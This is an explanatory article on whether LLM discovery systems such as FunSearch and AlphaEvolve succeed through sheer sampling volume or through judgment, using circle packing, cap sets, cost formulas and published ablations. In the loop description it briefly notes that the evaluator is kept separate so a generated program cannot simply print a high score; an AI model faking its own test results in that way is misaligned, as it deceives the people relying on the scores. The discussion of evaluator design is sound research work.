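# Sampling volume versus judgment in AI discovery systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

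## How language models search for programs and run experiments

Since 2023, several research groups have built software in which a large language model writes computer programs, an automatic test scores them, and the model tries to improve on the highest-scoring ones. The two best-known examples are Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), which were followed by similar open-source systems. People use these systems to look for mathematical constructions, faster algorithms and better ways to run data centres. The method has no settled name. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) calls it "code evolution", while *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) uses "discovery harnesses" for the software around the model that controls what it reads and stores what it writes.

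A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it is given, called the prompt. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, typically a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, sending the same prompt a hundred times can produce a hundred different programs. Each program the model writes, whether from scratch or by editing an earlier one, is called a sample.

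Companies that sell access to language models charge for each sample by the token, with separate prices for prompt and answer tokens. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) rebuilt FunSearch for working mathematicians in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*. They therefore weight the two kinds of token by price when they set the budget for a run.

### A task that a computer can check

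The method suits problems that are easy to check and hard to solve. Packing circles is a convenient example, and researchers use it often. The task is to place a fixed number of circles, of any sizes, inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A solution is a list of numbers, two coordinates for each centre and one radius, which makes 78 numbers for 26 circles. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, writes the rules as inequalities. Circle *i*, with centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, stays inside the square if

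rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ,

and two circles *i* and *j* do not overlap if

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

With 26 circles, a computer has 325 pairs to compare, which it can do in a tiny fraction of a second. Finding a good arrangement is much harder because the problem has many local optima, which are packings that no small shift can improve even though a quite different packing is better.

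*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator before the search begins. The evaluator is code that runs each candidate program and scores it. Here it checks the inequalities and adds up the radii. The starting program can be crude. One that places 25 equal circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fits a small twenty-sixth into one of the gaps scores about 2.541. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give 2.634 as the record for 26 circles before their work, so a search that starts from the grid begins only about 3.5 per cent below that record.

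Graded scores help the search a great deal because they show which of two failed programs came closer to succeeding, which a pass or fail does not. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FunSearch, lists graded feedback as one of the conditions under which the system works best.

### One turn of the loop

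From this point the software runs unattended. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) sets out the cycle that AlphaEvolve and an open-source counterpart, OpenEvolve, have in common, and puts the number of repetitions at hundreds to thousands. For circle packing, one turn might go like this:

1. The software picks a program, the "parent", from a database of earlier ones. On the first turn the database holds only the grid program.
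2. It assembles a prompt from the task description, the parent's source code and its score, often with a few other programs for inspiration. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also carry equations, research papers and the output of earlier runs.
3. The model writes a candidate. It may return a whole new program or only an edit, in the form of a passage of old code and the text that should replace it. Suppose this candidate takes a list of centres and computes the best possible radii for them. Standard software does that exactly, because once the centres are fixed every rule becomes a linear inequality in the radii.
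4. The evaluator runs the candidate under a time limit and scores the result. If two circles overlap by a hair, the packing is invalid. In Sander's version of the loop the checker shares no code with the candidate and adds up the radii itself, so a program cannot simply print a high score.
5. The database stores the program with its score, and the next turn can draw on it. A later candidate might nudge the centres at random, recompute the radii and keep each nudge that raises the sum.

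The second idea in this example builds on the first through the prompt. FunSearch keeps the model's parameters fixed throughout the run, so earlier programs can influence later ones only through the prompt. If the prompt left them out, the method would be independent sampling, in which the model generates many programs from the task description alone, with no feedback, and the user keeps the best.

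### Populations and islands

The programs that the software keeps for reuse are called the population. Systems differ widely in how much they keep. Sander's loop keeps one program, the best so far, and a list of the last 12 ideas with their results. The simple harnesses that Sakarvadia and colleagues built keep up to 15 programs and drop the lowest-scoring one whenever they exceed that limit. FunSearch stores every program that runs correctly but deletes some of them from time to time.

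Keeping other programs besides the best one helps the search avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. If every prompt shows the model the same grid, the model tends to write variations on it, which fill the database and then appear in later prompts. This is usually called premature convergence. A common remedy is to divide the programs into islands, which are subpopulations that evolve separately, so that one can refine grids while another works on rings or honeycomb patterns.

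Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe how FunSearch divides its programs into separate groups, called islands. Each island begins with a copy of the starting program. To build a prompt, the software picks an island at random and draws programs from it. The new program that results is added to the same island. Every four hours, the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the top program from a randomly chosen remaining island. The researchers compare each island to a small separate experiment, which ends early if it gets stuck and runs longer if it is promising.

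Within an island, higher-scoring programs are more likely to become parents. FunSearch groups programs that earn identical scores on the test inputs and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a "temperature". A lower T favours high scores more strongly. If two groups of packing programs score 2.54 and 2.60, the better group is about 1.8 times as likely to supply the parent when T is 0.1, and about 20 times as likely when T is 0.02. FunSearch lowers T gradually as an island fills, then raises it again and repeats the cycle. Within the chosen group, it favours shorter programs.

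This rule selects programs by score alone, regardless of why they scored well. The model has to apply any understanding of circles when it reads the chosen programs and writes the next one. FunSearch's prompts encourage this by showing two programs, the lower-scoring one first, and then the opening line of a third, which the model completes. The model can compare the two and extend the improvement, or it can write something unrelated, and the loop accepts either.

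### When the system also chooses the experiment

In circle packing, a person defines what counts as a better solution before any program runs. An automated scientist has more to decide, including which experiment to run and what the result means. *The more you automate, the less you see* traces the goal of automating science to machines that predate language models, such as the "Robot Scientist" of King and colleagues, which identified the functions of yeast genes. The paper divides the work of current systems into hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and peer review.

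*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system of this kind that does machine-learning research. A language model proposes research directions, each with a rationale and a plan for experiments, and discards those too similar to published work. It then writes the code and runs it. After each experiment, the model reads the results and takes notes, which it uses to plan further experiments and write the paper. For now, the system runs only computational experiments.

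The AI Scientist also uses a scoring loop. Between stages of experiments, it carries forward the version of the code that performed best, much as a program database would. But unlike a circle-packing problem, a research question seldom comes with an evaluator that settles it. If a new training method raises a small network's accuracy by half a point, somebody has to decide whether the gain is noise, whether it would hold up in a larger network, and whether finding out is worth another week of computing time.

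### A million tries or ten

Suppose two systems find the same record packing of 26 circles, one by writing a million programs and keeping the best, the other by writing ten, each a sensible change to the last. The evaluator gives both the same score because the 78 numbers that specify the circles' positions and radii are identical, and a mathematician who only wants the packing has no reason to prefer either system. But the difference in how they found it suggests that they would need to write very different numbers of programs to make their next discovery.

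AI discovery systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve rely on both sampling volume and judgment. Sampling volume is the number of candidates that a system generates and evaluates before it reaches a result. Judgment is whatever makes the next candidate more likely to succeed than a new sample from the same model given only the task. It is hard to tell from a successful result how much each contributed.

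The proportion matters because every candidate has to pass through the evaluator. The total cost of a search is roughly the number of samples multiplied by the cost of writing one and testing it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study that applied AlphaEvolve to many mathematical problems, points out that when each evaluation has a fixed time allowance, total evaluation time grows in direct proportion to the number of calls to the model. The allowance itself varies enormously between tasks. Novikov and colleagues mention evaluations that take seconds on one device, and regard about 100 hours of computing per candidate as feasible for AlphaEvolve. On a single machine, those two cases work out as follows:

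| Time per evaluation | Ten tries | A million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 seconds | about 12 days |
| 100 hours | about 6 weeks | about 11,400 years |

For circle packing, it hardly matters whether a system needs many tries or few, because a run that takes twelve days on one machine takes an afternoon on a modest cluster. But a system that needs a million tries is useless when each test means training a neural network or synthesizing a compound, even if it has an impressive record on problems with cheap tests. If past results came mostly from volume, falling computing prices will bring more of them, but mainly where tests are already cheap. If the results came largely from judgment, the method has a better chance of working for expensive experiments, and a model with better judgment might achieve more with the same laboratory or the same chips.

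The number of samples is an incomplete measure of how much searching a system does. A program that shuffles circles for ten minutes and prints the best packing it found is one sample, but it may have tested millions of arrangements. Samples also differ in how much they cost to generate, so Sakarvadia and colleagues compare systems by tokens instead of evaluations. Gideoni and colleagues note that prompts full of earlier programs make each new program more expensive. Waiting time also differs, because independent samples can all run at once if there are enough machines, while a sample that builds on the previous one has to wait for its result.

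Whether extra thinking before each try saves money depends on the price of a test. Suppose a candidate program costs one cent to write, and extra thinking raises that to ten dollars. If a test also costs one cent, the system needs about 500 times fewer tries to break even. If a test costs 1,000 dollars, the extra thinking adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of each try, so it pays for itself if it saves about one try in a hundred.

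## What separates sampling volume from judgment

Measuring judgment requires an estimate of what sampling volume alone would have achieved. Independent sampling provides that baseline because its results depend only on the model's existing knowledge and the number of tries.

### What volume alone can do

Suppose every draw has the same chance p of success, where success means scoring above a chosen target. One draw fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

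1 − (1 − p)^N.

Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe*, derive this formula as a limiting case of AI discovery systems in general: it holds when the prompt ignores all earlier results. Setting the chance to one half and solving for N gives the number of draws needed for even odds:

N = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.69/p when p is small.

If each draw independently succeeds with a small probability p, an even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p draws. That is 69 draws when p is 1 per cent and about 690,000 when p is one in a million. A 95 per cent chance takes about 3/p draws.

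A footnote in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes a model that has a 50% chance of getting each step of a ten-step problem right. It gets all ten right in one of 1,024 attempts on average, so it needs about 709 samples for an even chance of solving the problem at least once.

Raising the target lowers p, the chance that a single draw meets it. p may even fall to zero, in which case no number of draws will help, but a tiny p is hard to tell from zero. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, picked ten of them that OpenAI's GPT-5 had failed in 32 runs. Epoch then ran GPT-5 on each problem 100 more times without a single success. But a problem with a p of 1 in 1,024 would still be unsolved after 132 attempts about 88 per cent of the time.

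### "Large Language Monkeys" and what followed

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence for volume. The study drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43 per cent. Five DeepSeek attempts per bug also solved more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o and cost less, at $10.80 in total against $39. But volume had limits. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small Pythia models solved nothing in 10,000 attempts each.

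Coverage in these experiments climbed smoothly over several orders of magnitude. The formula implies that the chance of failure on any single problem should shrink exponentially, yet the average over many problems improved far more slowly, roughly as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to a small number of problems with very low p. After ten draws, a problem with a p of one half is almost certainly solved, while one with a p of 1 in 1,000 has about a 1 per cent chance. The smooth curve therefore describes a mixed collection of problems. A discovery run usually has one problem, and success stays unlikely until N approaches 1/p and becomes likely soon after.

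Coverage also overstates what a user gets when nothing reliably picks out the correct attempt. On a set of mathematics word problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of a small Llama model from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent by increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000. The methods they tried for choosing a final answer, such as majority voting, improved by less than one percentage point. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a related limit in programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. In those tasks, p is the chance of passing the tests, and drawing more programs does not lower the proportion of wrong ones among those that pass.

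They also found that programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. Both could be true if stronger models make fewer mistakes but their mistakes are harder to catch. Either way, the same evaluator can err at different rates for different models.

On FrontierMath, 32 runs of GPT-5 raised the share of problems solved at least once from 29 to 46 per cent. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last only 1.5, and Epoch AI guessed that this share would level off below 50 per cent. A newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro, has since reached about that level, solving 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42 per cent of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

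McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave frontier models very large token budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly, which improved results on every benchmark where they tested it. Splitting the budget among isolated parallel attempts, instead of spending it on one long attempt, helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least where the model worked in an environment that kept its changes, such as a code repository. Discovery systems are more like the second case because they store work for later attempts to extend.

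### The gain from judgment

The gain from judgment can now have an exact definition. Take a target score, and find how many samples independent sampling needs for even odds of reaching it. Then find how many the system needs for the same odds, using the same model and evaluator. The gain is

G = (independent samples needed) / (samples the system needs).

If independent sampling needs 1,000 samples and the system needs 200, G is 5. A G of 1 means the system has no advantage over independent sampling, and a G below 1 means the user would do better to ignore earlier results and sample independently.

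The ten-step problem shows how large G can get. Suppose the evaluator awards a point for each correct step, the system saves the best program so far, and each new sample attempts only the next step. Each sample then has a one-in-two chance of getting that step right, and 19 samples give even odds of completing all ten. Independent sampling needs 709 samples for the same odds, so G is about 37, even though the model's chance of getting any single step right is the same in both cases.

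This gain depends on an evaluator that rewards partial progress. In one of Ellis and Castro's test problems, programs had to find a short route through a grid that visits every open cell and whose moves read the same forwards and backwards. The evaluator gave zero to any route that broke a rule, so a program that covered nine-tenths of the cells scored the same as one that covered none. In 286 runs with ten generators and three search methods, more than 120,000 programs all scored zero. No search method could use its earlier results, because the scores didn't distinguish near misses from useless programs.

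G also depends on the target score. A few fresh draws may be enough to reach a modest score, which leaves little room for improvement. For a record score, p may be so close to zero that measuring the baseline would take an impractical number of draws. A system's reported gain therefore means little without the target score used to measure it.

Published baselines also need care, because similar names cover different procedures. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) sample programs from the task description alone, which matches the definition here. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) use "repeated sampling" for a procedure that repeatedly edits a supplied starting program. Ellis and Castro's "Best-of-N" lets the prompt change with the run's history, so it already includes some of the judgment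 that G is meant to capture.

### Why a sample gain is not a cost gain

The cost of a search is

total cost = N × (cost of writing one sample + cost of evaluating it).

Guided samples usually use more tokens because their prompts are longer. Suppose a guided system reaches the target with 200 samples of 30,000 tokens each, while independent sampling needs 1,000 samples of 5,000 tokens. These figures are within or close to the ranges that Oved and colleagues measured. The guided system uses 6 million tokens and independent sampling uses 5 million. If evaluation costs nothing, the guided search is 20 per cent more expensive despite a G of 5.

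If each evaluation costs $10, however, the evaluation bills are $2,000 and $10,000. At $2 per million tokens, writing the programs adds only $12 and $10. At that token price the guided system becomes cheaper once an evaluation costs more than a quarter of a cent. In general,

cost gain = G × (independent writing cost + evaluation cost) / (guided writing cost + evaluation cost),

with all costs per sample. As evaluation grows more expensive, the fraction approaches 1 and the cost gain approaches G.

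Researchers do not always include both costs in the budget. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) counts generation, retries and calls that guide the search, but not running the evaluator. That is reasonable when a test takes a second, but in the $10 example it would leave out over 99 per cent of the cost.

Counting only samples can be just as misleading. On one of Ellis and Castro's problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 needed 39 iterations. With the same search method, eb1, a closed-source generator that combines several models and checks their work internally, typically needed one. A single call to eb1 may involve a lot of hidden computation, so the 39-fold difference in iterations does not measure a saving in computation. It is also not a gain from judgment as defined here, because the models differ.

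### Where judgment can sit

Judgment in the everyday sense can enter a discovery system in four places, but G captures only two of them.

| Place | Example in circle packing | Does it enter G? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prior knowledge | Knowing a standard method for finding the best radii | No. Both sides use the same model, so it raises p |
| Use of earlier results | Extending the best program so far | Yes |
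| The rule for what to build on or evaluate | Favouring high-scoring parents, or rejecting near-copies before testing | Yes |
| The human set-up | The task description, starting program and evaluator | No, if both sides get the same set-up |

Because the baseline includes the model's knowledge, a better model can lower G even when the guided system needs fewer samples. Suppose a new model raises p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so independent sampling needs 69 draws instead of 693. If the guided system needs 35 samples instead of 139, G falls from 5 to 2. A low G may just mean that the model is good enough to need little guidance.

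Beck and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of using earlier results. Their method, Hill Sampling, prompts the model for many edits to the best program so far, switches to any edit that scores at least as well, and stores nothing else. With equal numbers of model calls, it beat repeated sampling on circle packing. On a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, the methods they compared did not differ significantly. Gideoni and colleagues built a looser variant, sequential conditioned sampling, whose prompts contain earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random with no preference for high scores.

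The selection rule can help or hurt, depending on the model. It can steer a capable model away from solutions that it would find with less guidance. Ellis and Castro gave Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in packing irregular tiles and compared two elaborate evolutionary methods with their simple Best-of-N search. EvoX, which also revises its own search strategy, raised the median score by 46 points, while AdaEvolve, which divides programs among islands, lowered it by 5. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, AdaEvolve scored zero in 8 of 11 runs, while Best-of-N had a median score of 28.7.

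How people set up the problem can matter more than any of this. Gideoni and colleagues tested three methods on the uncertainty inequality, a problem in which lower values are better. Independent sampling, sequential conditioned sampling and the open-source evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions more easily, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. Because all three improved equally, comparing them under either formulation would not show the effect of the rewrite. The improvement came from people's judgment about the search space, the set of solutions that the formulation and evaluator allow a system to find.

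### Hard cases

A model that weighs fifty ideas in its reasoning and submits one program has produced one sample, which takes one evaluation. If the independent baseline uses the same model with the same allowance for reasoning, the reasoning raises p for both systems and is not counted in G. If only the guided system can reason at length, the extra reasoning inflates G. In both cases, the reasoning tokens count toward the compute used to write the program.

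*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* offers some evidence that working longer on each candidate can improve results. On circle packing, with the same model and 40 million tokens, coding agents produced 452 candidates and reached a score of 2.636, while OpenEvolve produced 1,510 with less work on each and reached 2.541. There were only two runs per condition, and the systems differed in other ways. The agents could also run evaluations while working on a candidate, so they tested more than the count of 452 suggests, and some of what looks like deeper thought was trial and error.

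A single sampled program can try a million arrangements. The choice of search routine reflects the model's knowledge, but the tries still count as volume, even though they happen while the evaluator runs the program. AlphaEvolve's search mode deliberately uses this. A fair comparison gives both sides the same time limit and counts that time as part of the compute used. The limit matters a good deal. Beck and colleagues saw a particularly large improvement when they let programs run for 20 seconds instead of 5.

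Luck can distort any estimate from a single run. If p is 1 in 1,000, independent sampling will occasionally succeed on its first draw, and anyone who compared that with the 693 draws needed for even odds would mistake the luck for great judgment. Less extreme luck can also mislead, since one run in twenty succeeds within about 0.05/p draws and one in twenty takes more than 3/p, nearly sixty times as many. The definition therefore uses even odds, which take repeated runs to estimate. Noisy scores are a further source of luck.

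In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 samples per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last by its expected score from one run and first by its expected best score from forty. Both rankings are valid, but the first measures average performance and the second measures the best result from repeated attempts. A best-of-forty result uses 8,000 samples, so the sample count N should include all of them.

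An expert hint in the prompt raises p before the search begins. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing suggests mixing circle sizes and names suitable optimization software. Gideoni and colleagues matched an earlier published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are weak evidence, because if the hints made no difference, a random split of the four successes would still favour the hinted prompt this strongly one time in five. Beck and colleagues removed the starting prompt and code from their circle-packing runs and still reached the same best score, but performance fell substantially when they removed the starting code for Erdős' minimum-overlap problem. How much a hint helps appears to depend on the problem and the model. If only the guided system receives the hint, part of the measured gain is due to the person who wrote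 it.

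## FunSearch and its two million programs

FunSearch is the clearest published case of discovery through very large numbers of samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues sampled on the order of a million programs to get their results. They used Codey, a Google model trained to write code, choosing a fast model over a slower one that wrote better programs.

### The cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known results are on the cap set problem, which concerns points with n coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their digits in every position are either all the same or all different, as with 0012, 0112 and 0212. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one for each n. For n = 2, the largest has four points, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to n = 6, where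 it is 112. For n = 8, there are 6,561 points and far too many collections of them to check one by one.

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest size grows. If it grows roughly like Cⁿ, they call C the capacity. The 2ⁿ points made only of 0s and 1s form a cap set, so C is at least 2. The best upper bound is about 2.756. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) gives the earlier lower bounds. Edel proved 2.2173 in 2004, and Tyrrell reached 2.2180 in 2023 with a SAT solver, a standard program for problems made of yes-or-no constraints.

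A cap set with s members in n dimensions proves that C is at least s^(1/n). Bounds found this way are weak, and even a set of 512 in eight dimensions gives only about 2.18. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Their members are also strings of n digits, each with exactly w non-zero digits. Any three members must have some position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and one other digit. No two members may have their non-zero digits in the same set of positions, so an admissible set can have at most as many members as there are ways to choose w positions out of n. A set that reaches this limit is called full-size and written I(n, w). I(15, 10), the target in most of FunSearch's published tests, has 3,003 members.

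### A greedy program with one function missing

People wrote the program that builds a cap set, except for one function, "priority", which the model writes. The fixed part, called the skeleton, uses this function to score every point. It then goes through the points from highest score to lowest and adds each one that does not complete a line with two points already in the set.

The starting version of that function returns 0 for every point. The skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, so it selects exactly the points made of 0s and 1s. In eight dimensions there are 256 of these, half of FunSearch's record of 512.

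Any function that returns numbers produces a valid cap set, so a bad function only lowers the score. The design is also strangely rigid, since the function ranks all the points before any are chosen. Ellenberg and colleagues, who rebuilt FunSearch for mathematicians, compare this to a chess engine that ranks every possible move before the game starts. Still, Romera-Paredes and colleagues got no better results from functions that could take into account the points already chosen.

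The skeleton sits inside the loop described earlier, with ten islands and four completions of each two-program prompt. The temperature T in the selection rule exp(s/T) starts at 0.1. If the score s is the size of the set, a group whose programs produce a set with one more member is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to supply a parent. The best group therefore supplies nearly all the parents on its island, and variety has to come from tied programs and other islands.

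FunSearch found a cap set of 512 in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. It also raised the lower bound on cap set capacity to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. *X-evolve* (2025) later raised the bound to 2.2203 with another search based on language models. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) then proved a bound above 2.2292 with a new recursive construction.

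### What the programs cost

FunSearch generated about two million programs to find I(15, 10). Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that generating that many with StarCoder, a free model with 15 billion parameters, would take two days. The run would use 15 GPUs, the chips that run the model, and five ordinary servers running 160 evaluators. It would cost $800 to $1,400 and use 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

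Two days is 172,800 seconds, so the evaluators have at most

160 × 172,800 / 2,000,000 ≈ 14 seconds

for each program on average, well inside the time limit of 120 seconds. The price per program, including both writing and testing, is 0.04 to 0.07 cents. If each test cost $1,000 instead, the same search would cost $2 billion.

The estimate covers one run of two million samples, whether or not the run finds the full-size set. Codey found the set in two of five runs, and StarCoder did not find it in any of five. At Codey's success rate, one success takes two and a half runs on average, or about five million programs. That would cost $2,000 to $3,500 if Codey's samples cost the same as StarCoder's.

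Most of the samples went on the last small improvement. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a critical review of FunSearch, reports figures for the best run that he got from one of its developers:

| Calls to the model | Members in the best set | Short of full size by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,842 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 2,535 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 2,928 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 3,003 | 0 |

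The first 840 calls closed 60 per cent of the gap. The last 75 members, 2.5 per cent of the set, took 95 per cent of the calls. An hour or two was enough to find a good set, but finding a full-size one took the rest of the run.

### Four runs in 140

The cap set of size 512 was much harder to find. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search 140 times, and only four runs found it. If each run sampled about a million programs, each success took about 35 million. At the StarCoder price, each success would cost roughly $14,000 to $25,000.

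The formula for independent draws also applies to whole runs. With a success rate of 4 in 140, a user needs about 24 runs for a 50 per cent chance of finding the set and just over 100 for a 95 per cent chance. Four successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and any rate from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 14 would fit the data. Someone who ran FunSearch ten times on this problem would probably have concluded that it could not beat the old record by this much.

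The same system looks reliable on easier targets. All 15 runs on admissible sets, across three choices of n and w, improved on Tyrrell's capacity bound. In online bin packing, where a program places items of different sizes into as few bins as possible as they arrive, all ten runs beat the two standard rules. The better rule, "best fit", used 3.9 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's programs used 0.44 per cent more on average.

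### Removing one part at a time

To find out what mattered besides volume, the researchers ran ablations, in which they removed parts of FunSearch and tried again to find I(15, 10). They also swapped the model. They ran each version five times.

| Version | What changed | Runs that found the full-size set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with Codey | Nothing | 2 |
| No merging | One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 |
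| Less diversity | One island instead of ten | 0 |
| No evolution | The starting prompt every time | 0 |
| No skeleton | The model writes code that lists all the candidates in order | 0 |
| StarCoder | A different model | 0 |
| Random mutation | Hand-designed random edits instead of a model | 0 |

The version of FunSearch without evolution samples independently, so it offers a baseline for G, the gain from judgment. The full system succeeded in two of five runs and the version without evolution in none of five. These counts alone are weak evidence of a gain, because if evolution made no difference, both successes would still come from the full system two times in nine. If each run without evolution drew two million programs, the ten million failures are compatible with a success rate as high as about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, an even chance of success takes 2.3 million draws. The full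 system, at its observed success rate, needs about 2.7 million, so G could be 1, meaning no gain.

The average scores are better evidence because they include every run, even those that fell short. Romera-Paredes and colleagues conclude from them that evolution and the skeleton matter most. A single island still produced large sets, but not a full-size one. Only evolution counts towards G, because the skeleton is part of the human set-up.

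StarCoder came close in its five failures, finding sets still large enough to beat the old capacity bound. The researchers concluded that the exact model mattered little as long as it had been trained on enough code.

Random mutation did much worse. Each edit inserted a new variable at a random place in the function, computed by an operation from a fixed list, and sometimes deleted or changed existing operations. The researchers tuned the edits to be able to reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had left out. After more than 50 million programs, no run had come within 240 members of the full-size set. Codey's best run was 75 short after 88,548 calls, less than a five-hundredth as many samples. This advantage comes from the model's prior knowledge of code, which G leaves out, but it greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

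Even so, random mutation did better than Romera-Paredes and colleagues had expected, which they attributed to the skeleton and the evolutionary loop. They believe that the model makes little use of the problem's context and is best seen as a source of varied, working programs with an occasional interesting idea. Most of its suggestions improve only slightly on earlier programs, and evolution accumulates the improvements.

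### The symmetry that people noticed

The largest step towards the 2.2202 bound came after people read the output. Before that, FunSearch had searched for I(12, 7) without special restrictions. Three of five runs found a full-size set, which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

The researchers then saw that the first successful function treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that a point kept the same score when the digits within a group rotated. To see the pattern more clearly, they ran FunSearch again from that function, with a tiny penalty for each high-ranking point that the skeleton rejected. This produced a longer function with a more obvious structure. They checked the set and found the same symmetry. All three successful runs had built symmetric sets, although fewer than 1 per cent of full-size I(12, 7) sets are symmetric.

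The FunSearch researchers rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets, which greatly shrank the search. For I(15, 10), an unrestricted skeleton ranks 3,003 × 2¹⁰ candidates, or about 3.1 million. The symmetric skeleton ranks 2,432 patterns, each standing for a family of rotated strings. In 24 dimensions with 17 non-zero digits, an unrestricted skeleton would rank about 45 billion candidates, while the symmetric one ranks fewer than 6 million patterns. That symmetric search found a set of 237,984 members, which gives the bound of 2.2202.

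The unrestricted search therefore added 0.0004 to the bound, and the symmetric searches added another 0.0018. About four-fifths of the improvement depended on a restriction that people chose, although they would not have thought of it without FunSearch's program. Davis credits the idea to Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author and an expert on cap sets. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Alexander Novikov, another co-author, describes it as the team's observation.

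A comparison with a SAT solver also shows how much the restriction mattered. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of a leading solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. The solver failed on I(12, 7) even with extra constraints that Tyrrell had designed by hand, while FunSearch solved it without such constraints. The solver also failed on I(15, 10), as did FunSearch until it had the symmetry. The researchers did not report a solver run with the symmetry built in, so the comparison on I(15, 10) is not like-for-like.

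### A model that hardly knows the problem

Davis argues that FunSearch's success is no evidence of how well the model understands mathematics. The model receives two priority functions and writes another like them, millions of times, without any information about how the skeleton uses them. Davis writes that a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have no opportunity to use its abilities.

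This is slightly overstated, because the functions include a one-line comment about ranking points for a cap set, and a model that had read about cap sets could use that hint. But the prompt leaves out the code that builds and scores the set, and the developers doubt that the model uses much context. The failure of random mutation shows that knowledge of programming helps a great deal, but it leaves open whether knowledge of mathematics does.

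If Davis is right, paying for a more capable model should do little for FunSearch. Tests by Ellenberg and colleagues fit that prediction. They ran seven models eight times each on the eight-dimensional cap set problem, with a budget of two million price-weighted tokens per run, enough for thousands of programs rather than millions. Codestral Mamba, at 50 cents a run, reached an average best score of 390. GPT-4o, at $20 a run, averaged 388. The largest set found had 448 members, and only two of the cheaper models found one that size. No run reached 512, even though the program that set that record was already public and some models may have seen it in training.

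Longer runs did not help much either. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, eight short runs costing $4 in total produced a best cap set of 379, while two long runs at $25 each reached 370 and 349. The short runs also did better on a second problem, about narrow patterns of whole numbers related to gaps between primes. On a third, which asks for grid points with no three forming an isosceles triangle, the better long run tied with them at 90. The researchers suggest that the model may rely too heavily on its own earlier programs, so a long run gets stuck on its early choices. Even $25 is a small budget compared with that of the original work, where the final improvement on I(15, 10) came after more than a million calls.

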